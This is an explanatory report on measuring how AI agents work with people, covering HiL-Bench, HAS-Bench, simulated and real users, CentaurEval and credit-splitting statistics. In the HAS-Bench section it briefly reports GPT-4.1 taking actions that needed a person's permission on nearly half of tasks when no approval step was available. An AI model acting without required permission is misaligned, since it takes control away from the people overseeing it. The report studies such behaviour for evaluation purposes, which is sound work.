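METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a submission acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those figures imply an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 submissions that failed. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) per task. If the estimates are right, a failed submission, which an automatic grader scores as zero, would still have saved about 30 minutes on average, not counting the time spent reading it.

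That saving is probably an overestimate. METR's staff made the estimates by comparing each submission with the developers' finished solution, which a person repairing the code would not have. The tasks also came from an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The average saving is based on only four passing submissions.

A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), asked people who maintain open-source projects to judge the work instead. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

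METR made that adjustment by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code is bad. On average, the acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterward.

The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. If a change counts as a success when it passes the tests and is more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 35 points to 24. So on roughly 11% of tasks, the agent produced a change that a maintainer would reject as it stood but considered nearly done. A developer might finish much of this work quickly. The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves, but not how long a repair would take,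 so the study can't show how much time a developer would save.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments. METR therefore says the results don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and better prompting or human feedback could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, and current agents may write code that needs fewer repairs.

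### What professionals do with an agent's output

Another way to judge unfinished work is to watch whether people use it. For their KOLAB dataset, published in October 2026, Hayati and colleagues recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals working with AI on problems from their own jobs. Each person planned a piece of work with at least five steps and mainly used Claude, though they could use other systems too. Annotators then labelled 692 cases in which a person acted on something an AI system had produced:

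- *Adopted*, 65.9%: the person used the output as it was. A music producer imported an AI-generated track straight into a video project.
- *Modified*, 19.1%: the person changed it first. An architect kept the zoning in a floor plan but rebuilt the walls to fix the route through the lobby.
- *Rejected*, 15.0%: the person reviewed it and didn't use it. A video producer abandoned a clip because its sound was unusable.

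End-to-end scoring could easily miss the value of the floor plan because the architect had to correct it. How often people adopted or modified outputs varied by field. Legal professionals adopted 57% of the outputs they acted on and modified 41%, nearly twice the modification rate of any other field. In science and computing, the adoption rate was 79%.

Adoption shows that a person used the output, but not that it was correct. The annotators labelled what people visibly did, so a lawyer who pastes in a clause with a mistake still counts as adopting it. The percentages also give a one-line suggestion the same weight as a complete plan and leave out any output that the person never acted on, so they can't show what share of the agents' work was useful or how much time it saved.

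Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, show how high an adoption figure can go while leaving this question open. They work for Knowtex, a company whose software drafts medical notes, and they measure how much of each draft a doctor keeps:

share kept = generated text the doctor keeps / all generated text

The measure adapts an idea from machine translation, where researchers score a translation by how much editing it needs. Across more than a million signed notes, doctors kept 97.99% of the text. But a false statement counts as kept if the doctor overlooks it, and a missing allergy doesn't lower the score because the doctor adds it without deleting anything. Some of the text was also carried over from earlier visits, and doctors may keep it without reading it.

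Kang and Zhang acknowledge these weaknesses and propose ways to detect them. One is to compare the amount of text kept with the time spent reviewing, since a doctor who keeps everything after almost no review has probably approved the draft without checking it. Another is to report how much of the final note came from the system, so that a very short draft can't score well. They did not publish results for either check, or the share of drafts that doctors signed, so the 97.99% figure is weak evidence of work saved.

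If a model could predict what people would do with a draft, testers could estimate the draft's usefulness without recruiting anyone. Hayati and colleagues tested this by showing models the recordings up to the moment the AI system delivered its output and asking whether the person would adopt, modify or reject it. They scored the answers by F1, averaged over the three labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Always answering "adopt" scores 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.39. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51, but on only about half of the cases.

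The models did worst on rejections, which matter most to someone deciding whether a draft is worth a person's time. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71% of the outputs that people rejected. Showing the models more of the earlier work didn't consistently help. Even when they could see the person's reaction and only had to name it, Claude Opus 5.5 scored just 0.68 and GPT-6 Astra 0.71. The models also judged the work poorly afterwards. Every model's estimates of professionals' 1-to-5 quality ratings had a larger average error than always guessing the most common rating. For now, testers have to give a draft to people to find out whether people can use it.

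## Testing with simulated people

Test designers often avoid the cost of recruiting people for every run by using a *simulated person*, which is a language model or script that plays the human part. The simplest only look up answers, while the most elaborate have a role, a personality and the authority to refuse an action.

| Kind of simulated person | How it replies | Help it can give |
|---|---|---|
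| Answer store | Returns a stored fact if a question asks for it | Clarification |
| Role-played customer | Improvises from a written goal and a list of facts | Clarification and consent |
| Replayed user | Imitates one real person from a recorded session | Clarification and feedback |
| Simulated colleague | Improvises within a role, with its own facts and permissions | Clarification, feedback and control |

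### HiL-Bench: a fixed store of answers

HiL-Bench, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators built it from 300 tasks that leading models could already solve. Half came from SWE-bench Pro and half from BIRD, a benchmark of questions that a system answers by querying a database. The annotators then added 1,131 *blockers*, three to five per task, by removing a necessary fact, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how fast counts as quick. In another, the question is about schools in northern California, but the schools named are in the south.

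An agent usually has to start work before it can find the blockers. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database questions but not explore the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 63% to 11%. An agent therefore can't do well just by sending a list of questions at the start.

A tool called ask_human simulates the person. It uses a language model to compare each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". The language model never changes, so later agents face the same test as earlier ones.

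Each task also had to pass two checks, which anyone building an answer store can copy:

- *The answers are necessary.* Without the tool, reference models pass no more than 5% of the time. This rules out success by guessing.
- *The answers are sufficient.* With every answer supplied at the start, at least one model passes about 90% of the time. This rules out broken tasks and tasks that are simply too hard.

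Like CentaurEval's selection rule, the first check makes the benefit of human help much larger than in ordinary work. HiL-Bench is therefore a poor guide to the size of the rule effect on a company's own tasks, though it is a good test of whether an agent asks. Because every task has blockers, the benchmark also can't show whether an agent would refrain from asking when the instructions are complete.

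Unlike most human colleagues, the answer store replies at once and its answers are always right. But it can't review a draft or withhold approval, and it rejects sensible questions that the annotators didn't foresee.

### Ask-F1

An agent could resolve every blocker by asking about everything, which would waste a real person's time. HiL-Bench therefore reports *Ask-F1* as well as the share of tasks passed. It combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolved:

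precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists GPT-5.3 Codex with a precision of 56% and a recall of 18%, for an Ask-F1 of 2 × 0.56 × 0.18 / (0.56 + 0.18), or 27%. Most of its questions resolved a blocker, but it asked far too few. An agent that asks too many questions also scores badly. If it asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, for an Ask-F1 of about 15%.

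A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean a better result. Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks three questions, all relevant, but misses the fourth blocker, so it fails the task with an Ask-F1 of 86%. A second agent asks eight questions, half of them relevant, and resolves all four blockers, so it can pass with an Ask-F1 of 67%. Which agent is more useful depends on how much time the four irrelevant questions take, which Ask-F1 doesn't measure.

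Testers should also state how they average Ask-F1. On the software tasks, Elfeki and colleagues report a precision of 56.6% and a recall of 38.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those figures imply an Ask-F1 of 45.6%, but the published score is 41.6%, probably because the researchers calculated Ask-F1 for each task and then averaged the results.

### HiL-Bench scores during 2026

When HiL-Bench came out in early 2026, four leading models scored 4% to 24% on Pass@3 when they had to ask for missing facts, and 75% to 89% when they were given all the facts. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the models could do the tasks but lacked the judgement to know when to ask.

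The gap exaggerates the weakness behind it, because one missed blocker is enough to fail a task, so an agent can resolve most blockers and still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 62% of blockers on the database tasks, which have about four each. If its chance on each blocker was 62%, independently of the others, it would resolve all four in 0.62⁴, or about 15%, of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts on 38% of tasks, which matches its actual Pass@3. The exact match is partly luck, since the same calculation for GPT-5.4 Pro gives less than 1% and its actual score was 17%.

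An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the coding tools that developers use. With its default settings, OpenAI's Codex had a Pass@3 of 7%. When the researchers gave it a tool like ask_human and told it that it would fail unless it asked, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and its Pass@3 rose to 53%. Similar changes raised Claude Code's Pass@3 only from 3% to 15%. A rule against inferring the answer from existing code affected Claude Code more than orders to ask did. A company that tests only the default settings could therefore reject a system that would ask well with different instructions.

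As of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 tops the leaderboard with 79.67%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33%. The ranked column is unlabeled but is probably Pass@3, because most of its scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), which Ask-F1 averages rarely would. GPT-5.3 Codex's score of 4.33% is also close to its original Pass@3 and far below its Ask-F1 of 27%.

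Even so, the new scores aren't directly comparable with the original 24%, which was Claude Opus 4.6's score. The current table gives the same model 38.33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has also risen, from about 20% to 35.33%, while the scores of the two GPT models from the original test have hardly changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the changes. Comparing models within the current table is safer, and there Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 39 points in the same scaffold.

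That is a large improvement, but it may not require an equally large improvement in asking questions. Under the same assumption of independent blockers, raising recall from 62% to 80% would raise Pass@3 from 38% to 79%. Pass@3 is also a generous measure for work that a person supervises, because few people would answer the same questions three times. If attempts at a task are independent, a Pass@3 of 80% means a single attempt succeeds between 41% and 80% of the time.

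Some of the gain probably comes from training. Elfeki and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for each relevant question and a penalty for each irrelevant one. The model became better at asking questions on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Developers of larger models may have done something similar. Familiarity with the test is another possible cause, since the table combines results from the 200 public tasks and the 100 private ones.

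### HAS-Bench: the same task with more or less help

An answer store can't show what feedback or control adds. HAS-Bench, which supplied the flight rebooking example, has a simulated colleague who can give all three kinds of help. It runs the same task at several levels of the Human Agency Scale. Its 397 tasks cover retail, telecoms, airlines, coding, research and bargaining. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 plays the colleague.

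Wu and colleagues tested five models at A1, where the agent works alone, and at A3, where it can ask the person for help. Pass@1 was 8.4 percentage points higher at A3 on average, but the gain differed greatly between models.

| Agent | Average change, six domains | Coding, A1 to A3 | Research, A1 to A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 points | 39.1% to 52.2% | 13.3% to 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +13.7 points | 36.5% to 44.3% | 6.7% to 40.0% |
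| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 points | 26.1% to 52.2% | 0% to 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 points | 20.0% to 28.7% | 20.0% to 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 points | 1.7% to 1.7% | 0% to 0% |

In retail, telecoms and airlines, the simulated customer has facts the agent needs, so A1 partly tests how well the agent guesses. Bargaining makes little sense without the other parties. The comparison is cleaner in coding and research, where the agent has the task description or research goal from the start. In coding, four of the five models improved, but Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, did not, although the simulated person contributed 41% of the steps.

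On the research tasks, only the two OpenAI models improved. Wu and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4's zero to its tendency to finish without consulting the person much. But GPT-4.1, which played the person, also graded the research and may have favoured related models. With only 30 research tasks and one run of each, there is too little data to distinguish between the two explanations.

More initiative from the simulated person helped on average but also did some harm. At A4, the simulated person volunteered information to GPT-4.1 without waiting for a question, which produced the 27 rescues and 13 breakages mentioned earlier. Rescues outnumbered breakages by 19 to 6 in coding, but only by 8 to 7 in research. A language model reviewed the 13 breakages and attributed 7 to information that came too early and 6 to redundant or distracting information. However, the simulated person always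 delivered a prepared message at a fixed turn. A real colleague could have waited for a better moment, so the breakages may be due more to the script than to human initiative.

Wu and colleagues also tested each kind of help separately. On tasks with actions that needed a person's permission, GPT-4.1 never took those actions without permission when only control was available. With only clarification or only feedback, it avoided doing so on just over half of the tasks. An answer store therefore can't replace a person who approves actions.

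The results also depend on which model plays the simulated person and what personality it is given. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 15% alone and between 26.7% and 40% with a simulated person, depending on which of four models played the part. Personality mattered even more in some domains. Wu and colleagues gave each domain three personalities, such as a novice programmer, a senior reviewer and an impatient "speed hacker" in coding. Scores with the best and worst personalities differed by 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but by less than 7 in the three customer-service domains.

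All five agents are old. A current model would probably fail fewer tasks alone, so a person would have fewer failures to fix, but it may also make better use of help, as the newer HiL-Bench scores suggest. Wu and colleagues had human reviewers check that a sample of the scenarios was realistic, but they did not compare the simulated people with real ones.

Collaborative Gym, a framework from 2024, has a person and an agent work in a shared environment where either can act without waiting for a turn. Two of HAS-Bench's measures come from it. *Delivery rate* is the share of runs that produce something to grade. *Initiative entropy* measures how evenly the participants share the lead. It is 0 when only one of them leads and 1 when they lead equally. If the agent takes three-quarters of the leading steps and the person takes the rest, the value is 0.81. A higher value isn't necessarily better,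 since a person may want the agent to lead.

### Replaying real users

Designers can base a simulated person on a recording of a real person working with an agent. But the recorded messages respond to what the original agent did. If the person complained that the agent had saved its changes too early, that complaint makes no sense as a reply to a new agent that waited.

*SWE-Together* (2026) simulates a user by giving a language model the real user's original messages and a condition for sending each one. Four annotators tested the simulation by comparing pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and trying to pick out the real one. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

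That is good evidence that the simulated users sound real, but not that they react correctly when an agent does something new. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) ran the same kind of scripted user in 89 sessions. When the new agent departed from the recording, the script often had no fitting message, so the simulated user accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. This happened at least once in 96% of the replays they examined. A test built on such a user could reward an agent for work that the real person would have rejected.

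The simulator SWE-WhatIf stores the user's reasons instead of a script. Language models extract from the recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what led the user to raise it. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator checks the work against those conditions, updates a list of unmet wishes and writes the next message in the user's style.

Kim, Wu and Kim tested whether simulators could distinguish better agent conduct from worse. They instructed one agent to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. With the SWE-WhatIf simulator, the agent that avoided them won 66% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that the simulator did not distinguish between the two. With the other three simulators, it won between 51% and 56%, which could be chance. However, in about half of its replays, SWE-WhatIf asked for extra work that the real user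 had never requested.

The score in these comparisons takes account of how often the user had to step in:

adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Suppose the real user sent seven messages after the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after three further messages scores 0.8 × 8/4, or 1.6, and one that needs fifteen scores 0.4. This scoring penalizes agents that stop for useful approvals as well as those that need constant correction.

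### Success rates with real people

Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with real people. In the larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer on 165 tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, with the same agent and grader. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

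The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving more information at once, staying polite and cooperating when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one attempt to return an air purifier, the simulated customer took three turns and the person took eight. This probably hides some of the advantage of a system that asks good questions, because it has little to ask a customer who volunteers everything.

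More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and better instructions did not easily solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal facts gradually and to get frustrated, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The human results have limits too. The participants were acting and had no parcel of their own to return. The researchers also kept only conversations that passed a language model's quality check, which may have removed some careless or confused participants. Real customers could therefore be harder to serve than the participants were.

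The smaller study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 retail tasks. It included three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had passed in all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States.

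The averages are close only because larger errors partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs. Chance explains some of the first difference, since a task that fails five times may pass on the sixth, and there were only three tasks per level. Still, the study suggests that subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score is a poor correction.

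Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tests with one simulated customer would miss this difference in service.

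Training simulated users on real conversations may help. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which such training substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance, exposing weaknesses that more cooperative simulated users had hidden. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, four models trained specifically to act like people also lowered the agent's success, but it fell below the level achieved with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions for the role.

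### Rankings of agents

Inflation does less harm if it raises every agent's score equally, because a buyer can still pick the best agent. Neither τ-bench study can show whether it does, since each tested only one agent with people.

*AutoSim* (2026) compares simulated users' rankings of search engines with official rankings from NIST, the US standards agency. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.72 over all the systems. Among the six closest systems, it was 0.87 in the 2024 data but only 0.33 in the 2023 data. The largest error was on a "manual" run, meaning one in which people intervened. NIST ranked it third of 14, and the simulated users ranked it tenth. A tester of bounded systems should look for a bias against human involvement, though one case doesn't establish it.

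More realistic simulated people don't always produce more useful rankings of agents. *AutoSim* found that a judge with no simulated personality agreed with NIST about as well as one with a personality. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games. The simulator whose ranking of the agents came closest to a reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

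Kim, Wu and Kim used SWE-WhatIf to rank five models as coding agents. Their ranking was closer to one from real users' sessions on Agent Arena, a public comparison site, than to other published rankings. Five models are too few to show much. The top model also changed with how the users worked, such as whether they gave details at the start or raised requests later.

A simulated person's satisfaction is a particularly weak basis for a ranking. *GAUGE* (2026) found that satisfaction with customer-service agents was unrelated to whether they completed the task, even when real people gave the ratings. A tester should therefore let the simulated person take part in the work but grade the result separately. The grader needs checking too. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the human participants considered 71% successful. The participants could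 have missed mistakes in the database, or the grader could have rejected valid solutions.

This evidence supports some uses of simulated people much better than others.

| Conclusion a tester wants to draw | Is a simulated person enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask for a fact it needs | Yes | The failure comes before any reply, so realism matters little |
| Having someone to help improves results | For a first indication | The gain appeared with every simulator in the HAS-Bench check, but nobody repeated it with people |
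| The size of that improvement | No | It changes with the model and personality that play the person |
| One agent is much better than another | Often | Large differences are more likely to survive than small ones |
| Which of two similar agents is better | No | Rankings of close rivals are unstable |
| The success rate to expect with customers | No | Real customers are less cooperative and more varied |
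| Staff will catch the agent's mistakes | No | A simulated reviewer doesn't get tired or have other work to do |

### Checking the simulated person

Testers can catch some faults before they recruit anyone by deliberately spoiling a simulated user and checking whether its quality score drops. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did this in ten ways, for example by telling the simulated user to approve broken work, change its goal or favour one agent. None of the four existing sets of measures they tried detected more than six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks. Their own measures detected all ten, but the researchers designed those measures with these faults in mind.

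Conclusions about real users still need some real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds. The repeated tasks also allow a rough correction:

corrected score = simulated score on all tasks + (score with people − simulated score) on the repeated tasks

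In an invented example, agent A passes 78% of 500 tasks with a simulated person and agent B passes 72%. People then repeat 50 of the tasks with both agents. On those 50, A passes 76% with the simulated person but 60% with people, while B passes 70% and 64%. Subtracting each agent's drop (16 points for A and 6 for B) from its score on all 500 tasks gives corrected scores of 62% for A and 66% for B, which puts B ahead.

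Fifty tasks are too few to be sure that B is better than A. If A's result with people differed from its simulated result on 18 of the 50, the 95% interval for its correction would extend about 16 points on either side of the estimate. The tester has good reason to doubt A's lead, but would need many more tasks with people to confirm the new order.

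## Testing with real people and separating their contribution

A simulated person can't show how much real staff would add to an agent's work, so testers eventually have to recruit people. The full design tests the agent alone, the person alone, and the two together, using the same tasks and grading. Researchers often drop one of these conditions for practical reasons, and the one they drop determines which conclusion they can't draw.

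| Missing condition | What the other two can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether a person improves on the agent's own results | Whether the agent helps the person |
| Agent alone | Whether the agent helps the person | Whether the work still needs the person |
| Person with agent | Which of them does better alone | Whether they help or hinder each other |

### Assigning people to tasks

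People who can choose when to use an agent will tend to use it where they expect it to help. Researchers should therefore randomly assign which attempts use the agent, or the comparison will partly measure how well people choose.

Each person also needs different tasks in the two conditions, because they would remember a task they had already attempted. The order matters too, since people get faster with practice and slower as they tire. The arrangement below, for four people and four tasks (A to D), deals with both problems. Each person does two tasks alone and two with the agent, and each task and each place in the order is also split evenly between the two conditions.

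| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone | B with agent | C with agent | D alone |
| 2 | B with agent | D alone | A alone | C with agent |
| 3 | C alone | A with agent | D with agent | B alone |
| 4 | D with agent | C alone | B alone | A with agent |

A larger test repeats the pattern with more people and assigns them to the rows at random. Balancing the order cancels out steady effects of practice and tiredness, but someone may still learn a technique from the agent on one task and use it when working without the agent on the next, which would make the agent look less useful than it is.

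Testers should record how experienced each person is, both in the work and in using AI tools. Random assignment evens out skill only on average, so in a small test, one condition can easily end up with the stronger people. The record also shows which staff the results are likely to apply to.

Finally, the tester should decide before the test starts how to handle attempts that run out of time. Dropping those attempts removes the hardest cases, probably more of them from one condition than the other. Counting them at the time limit keeps them in but understates how long they would have taken.

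### CentaurEval's four conditions

CentaurEval, the programming benchmark whose tasks agents nearly always fail, includes all three conditions and adds a fourth. Luo and colleagues recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates, with an average age of 21, who all used AI coding tools regularly. Over two sessions a day apart, each person did two tasks without AI and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4. Each of these two conditions had 90 attempts, and their order was balanced. The agent alone attempted 450 tasks built from the same 45 templates.

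In the extra condition, a researcher gave the agent procedural help, such as running a command in the right software environment or installing a package that the project listed but the computer lacked. The researcher was not allowed to comment on the solution itself.

| Condition | Tasks passed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.67% (3 of 450) | 19.24% |
| Agent with procedural help | 2.89% (13 of 450) | 30.13% |
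| Person alone | 18.89% (17 of 90) | 33.53% |
| Person with agent | 31.11% (28 of 90) | 50.27% |

The procedural condition shows that a test can easily overstate what people contribute. The person with the agent scored 31 points higher than the agent alone on the share of tests passed, but procedural help alone produced 11 of those points. About a third of the apparent human contribution therefore required no judgement about the task, and better software might have supplied it. On whole tasks passed, the gain was 30 points, and procedural help accounted for only 2 of them.

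The pairs also used more tokens, 2.2 million per task compared with 0.5 million for the agent alone. That probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the agent alone still passed only 3.11% of tasks when given ten attempts, which would use about 5 million tokens.

The choice of tasks matters far more. The benchmark includes only tasks that agents nearly always fail, so the 30-point gain from adding a person is weak evidence of how much a person would help in ordinary programming. The designers also made the descriptions wordy so that language models would struggle. The 12-point gain from adding the agent to a person is also specific to these tasks, because the designers included tedious parts that are slow to write by hand. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues expect later agents to solve some of the tasks alone.

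CentaurEval's timeout rule counts every failed attempt as 60 minutes, however long it took. Under that rule, people averaged 53 minutes alone and 47 with the agent, a saving of about 7 minutes before rounding. The agent alone averaged almost 60 minutes, although its runs seem to have lasted less than four. A separate breakdown by type of programmer appears to give the actual times, which average about 46 minutes for people alone and 43 with the agent. On those figures, about half of the saving comes from the rule, because people failed less often with the agent and so had fewer attempts counted as 60 minutes.

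### Dividing the credit

CentaurEval's pass rates give two simple measures of contribution:

- gain over the person = 31.11 − 18.89 = 12.22 points
- gain over the agent = 31.11 − 0.67 = 30.44 points

The two gains can't be treated as shares of the 31.11% that the pairs achieved. They add up to more than that, 42.66 points, because both include successes that needed the person and the agent together.

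The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, does produce shares. It averages what each partner achieves alone and what that partner adds to the other:

agent's credit = ½ × agent alone + ½ × (together − person alone)

person's credit = ½ × person alone + ½ × (together − agent alone)

The agent's credit is half of 0.67 plus half of 12.22, or about 6.4 points. The person's credit is half of 18.89 plus half of 30.44, or about 24.7 points. The two credits add up to 31.11.

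The share of the value that people contribute changes with the difficulty of the tasks, even though the agent and the participants are the same, so the four-fifths figure can't be generalized to all AI-assisted programming.

| CentaurEval tasks | Agent alone | Person alone | Together | Agent's credit | Person's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 4.0 points | 39.3 points |
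| Medium | 0.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 7.0 points | 19.7 points |
| Hard | 0% | 6.7% | 23.3% | 8.3 points | 15.0 points |

The agent gets 9% of the credit on easy tasks and 36% on hard ones. These shares are rough because there were only 30 human attempts per condition at each level. The split would change much more on tasks that agents can often do alone. In the earlier invented example, workers pass 70% of tasks alone, system A passes 60%, and together they pass 82%, so the system gets 36 of the 82 points and the worker gets 46.

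The agent's share of the credit also depends on the scoring method. If CentaurEval's credit is split based on the share of tests passed, the agent gets 18.0 of 50.3 points, or 36%, compared with 21% when it is split based on whole tasks.

The split also cannot show who had the useful ideas. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a participant and an agent had to combine their ideas to solve a puzzle in which a program removes matching pairs from a grid. Working alone, the agent copied a hopelessly slow search from old code supplied with the task. The participant told it to remove any pair it could find and start again, which was the right idea but still too slow. The agent then suggested rechecking only the rows and columns that each move had changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do so. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, the agent corrected them, and the program passed.

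### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect a rise like CentaurEval's, from 18.89% to 31.11%. The usual standard is *80% power*, a four-in-five chance of getting a statistically significant result if the rise is real, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every attempt is independent, then

attempts per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

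where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 193 attempts in each condition, or 386 in all. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

Luo and colleagues report a clearly significant result (p = 0.007) from only 90 attempts per condition. If the attempts had been independent, 17 successes against 28 would have given a p-value of about 0.06, just short of significance. Their p-value is lower because they used a paired test, which matches attempts in the two conditions and counts only the pairs with different results. Such a test gives p = 0.007 if 15 pairs differed, 13 in favour of working with the agent and 2 against.

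Pairing helps because people differ so much in skill that some may pass both tasks and others may fail both. A paired test sets these people's results aside instead of treating them as noise. If the results within each pair had been unrelated, about 34 of the 90 pairs would have differed. If as few pairs differ as the p-value implies, about 85 pairs (170 attempts) would give 80% power. A tester should plan for more, since another group of people may be less consistent.

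If each person works in only one condition, repeated attempts by the same person increase the number of attempts needed, because four attempts by one programmer provide less information than four by different programmers. The tester has to multiply the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four attempts each and a correlation of 0.3, the 193 attempts per condition become about 367. It is therefore usually better to have each person work in both conditions.

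### Pairs that do worse than the better partner

In CentaurEval, the person with the agent beat both the person alone and the agent alone. Earlier research did not usually find this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had all three conditions. It measured differences by Hedges' g, the gap between two averages expressed in standard deviations.

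On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A test without an agent-alone condition would have shown only the improvement.

When people alone beat the AI system, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54).

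Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. In both, participants saw the AI system's prediction before giving their own answer.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the system, while people who are bad at it don't. This matters because the person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems studied.

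The hotel reviews also show why the Shapley split is a poor guide to whether to keep a person involved. Involving the person lowered accuracy by 4 points, yet the split gives them 25.5 points of credit (half of 55 plus half of −4). Most of that credit is for accuracy that guessing could achieve. If tossing a coin would get half the reviews right, and only accuracy above that level counts, the person's credit falls to 0.5 points. A company deciding whether to keep a person involved should look at the gain over the agent alone, which is −4 points here.

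It is unclear how far these results apply to today's agents. Most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, and in those the combination clearly did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19), but there were few such results and the average could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that a person or an AI system couldn't attempt alone. An airline passenger who knows which cabin to book gives an agent information it needs, which is quite different from giving a second opinion on a hotel review.

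The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. In the typical study, participants completed about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with that feedback. The person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in those conditions (g = 0.12), and slightly worse in conditions without feedback (g = −0.17).

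The evidence that feedback has an effect is tentative, because the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so some other difference between them may explain the result. Still, employees usually get to know a tool over weeks, so a test should allow some practice, give people the feedback they would get at work, and report the later tasks separately.

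### CORE-Bench: how much help did the agent need?

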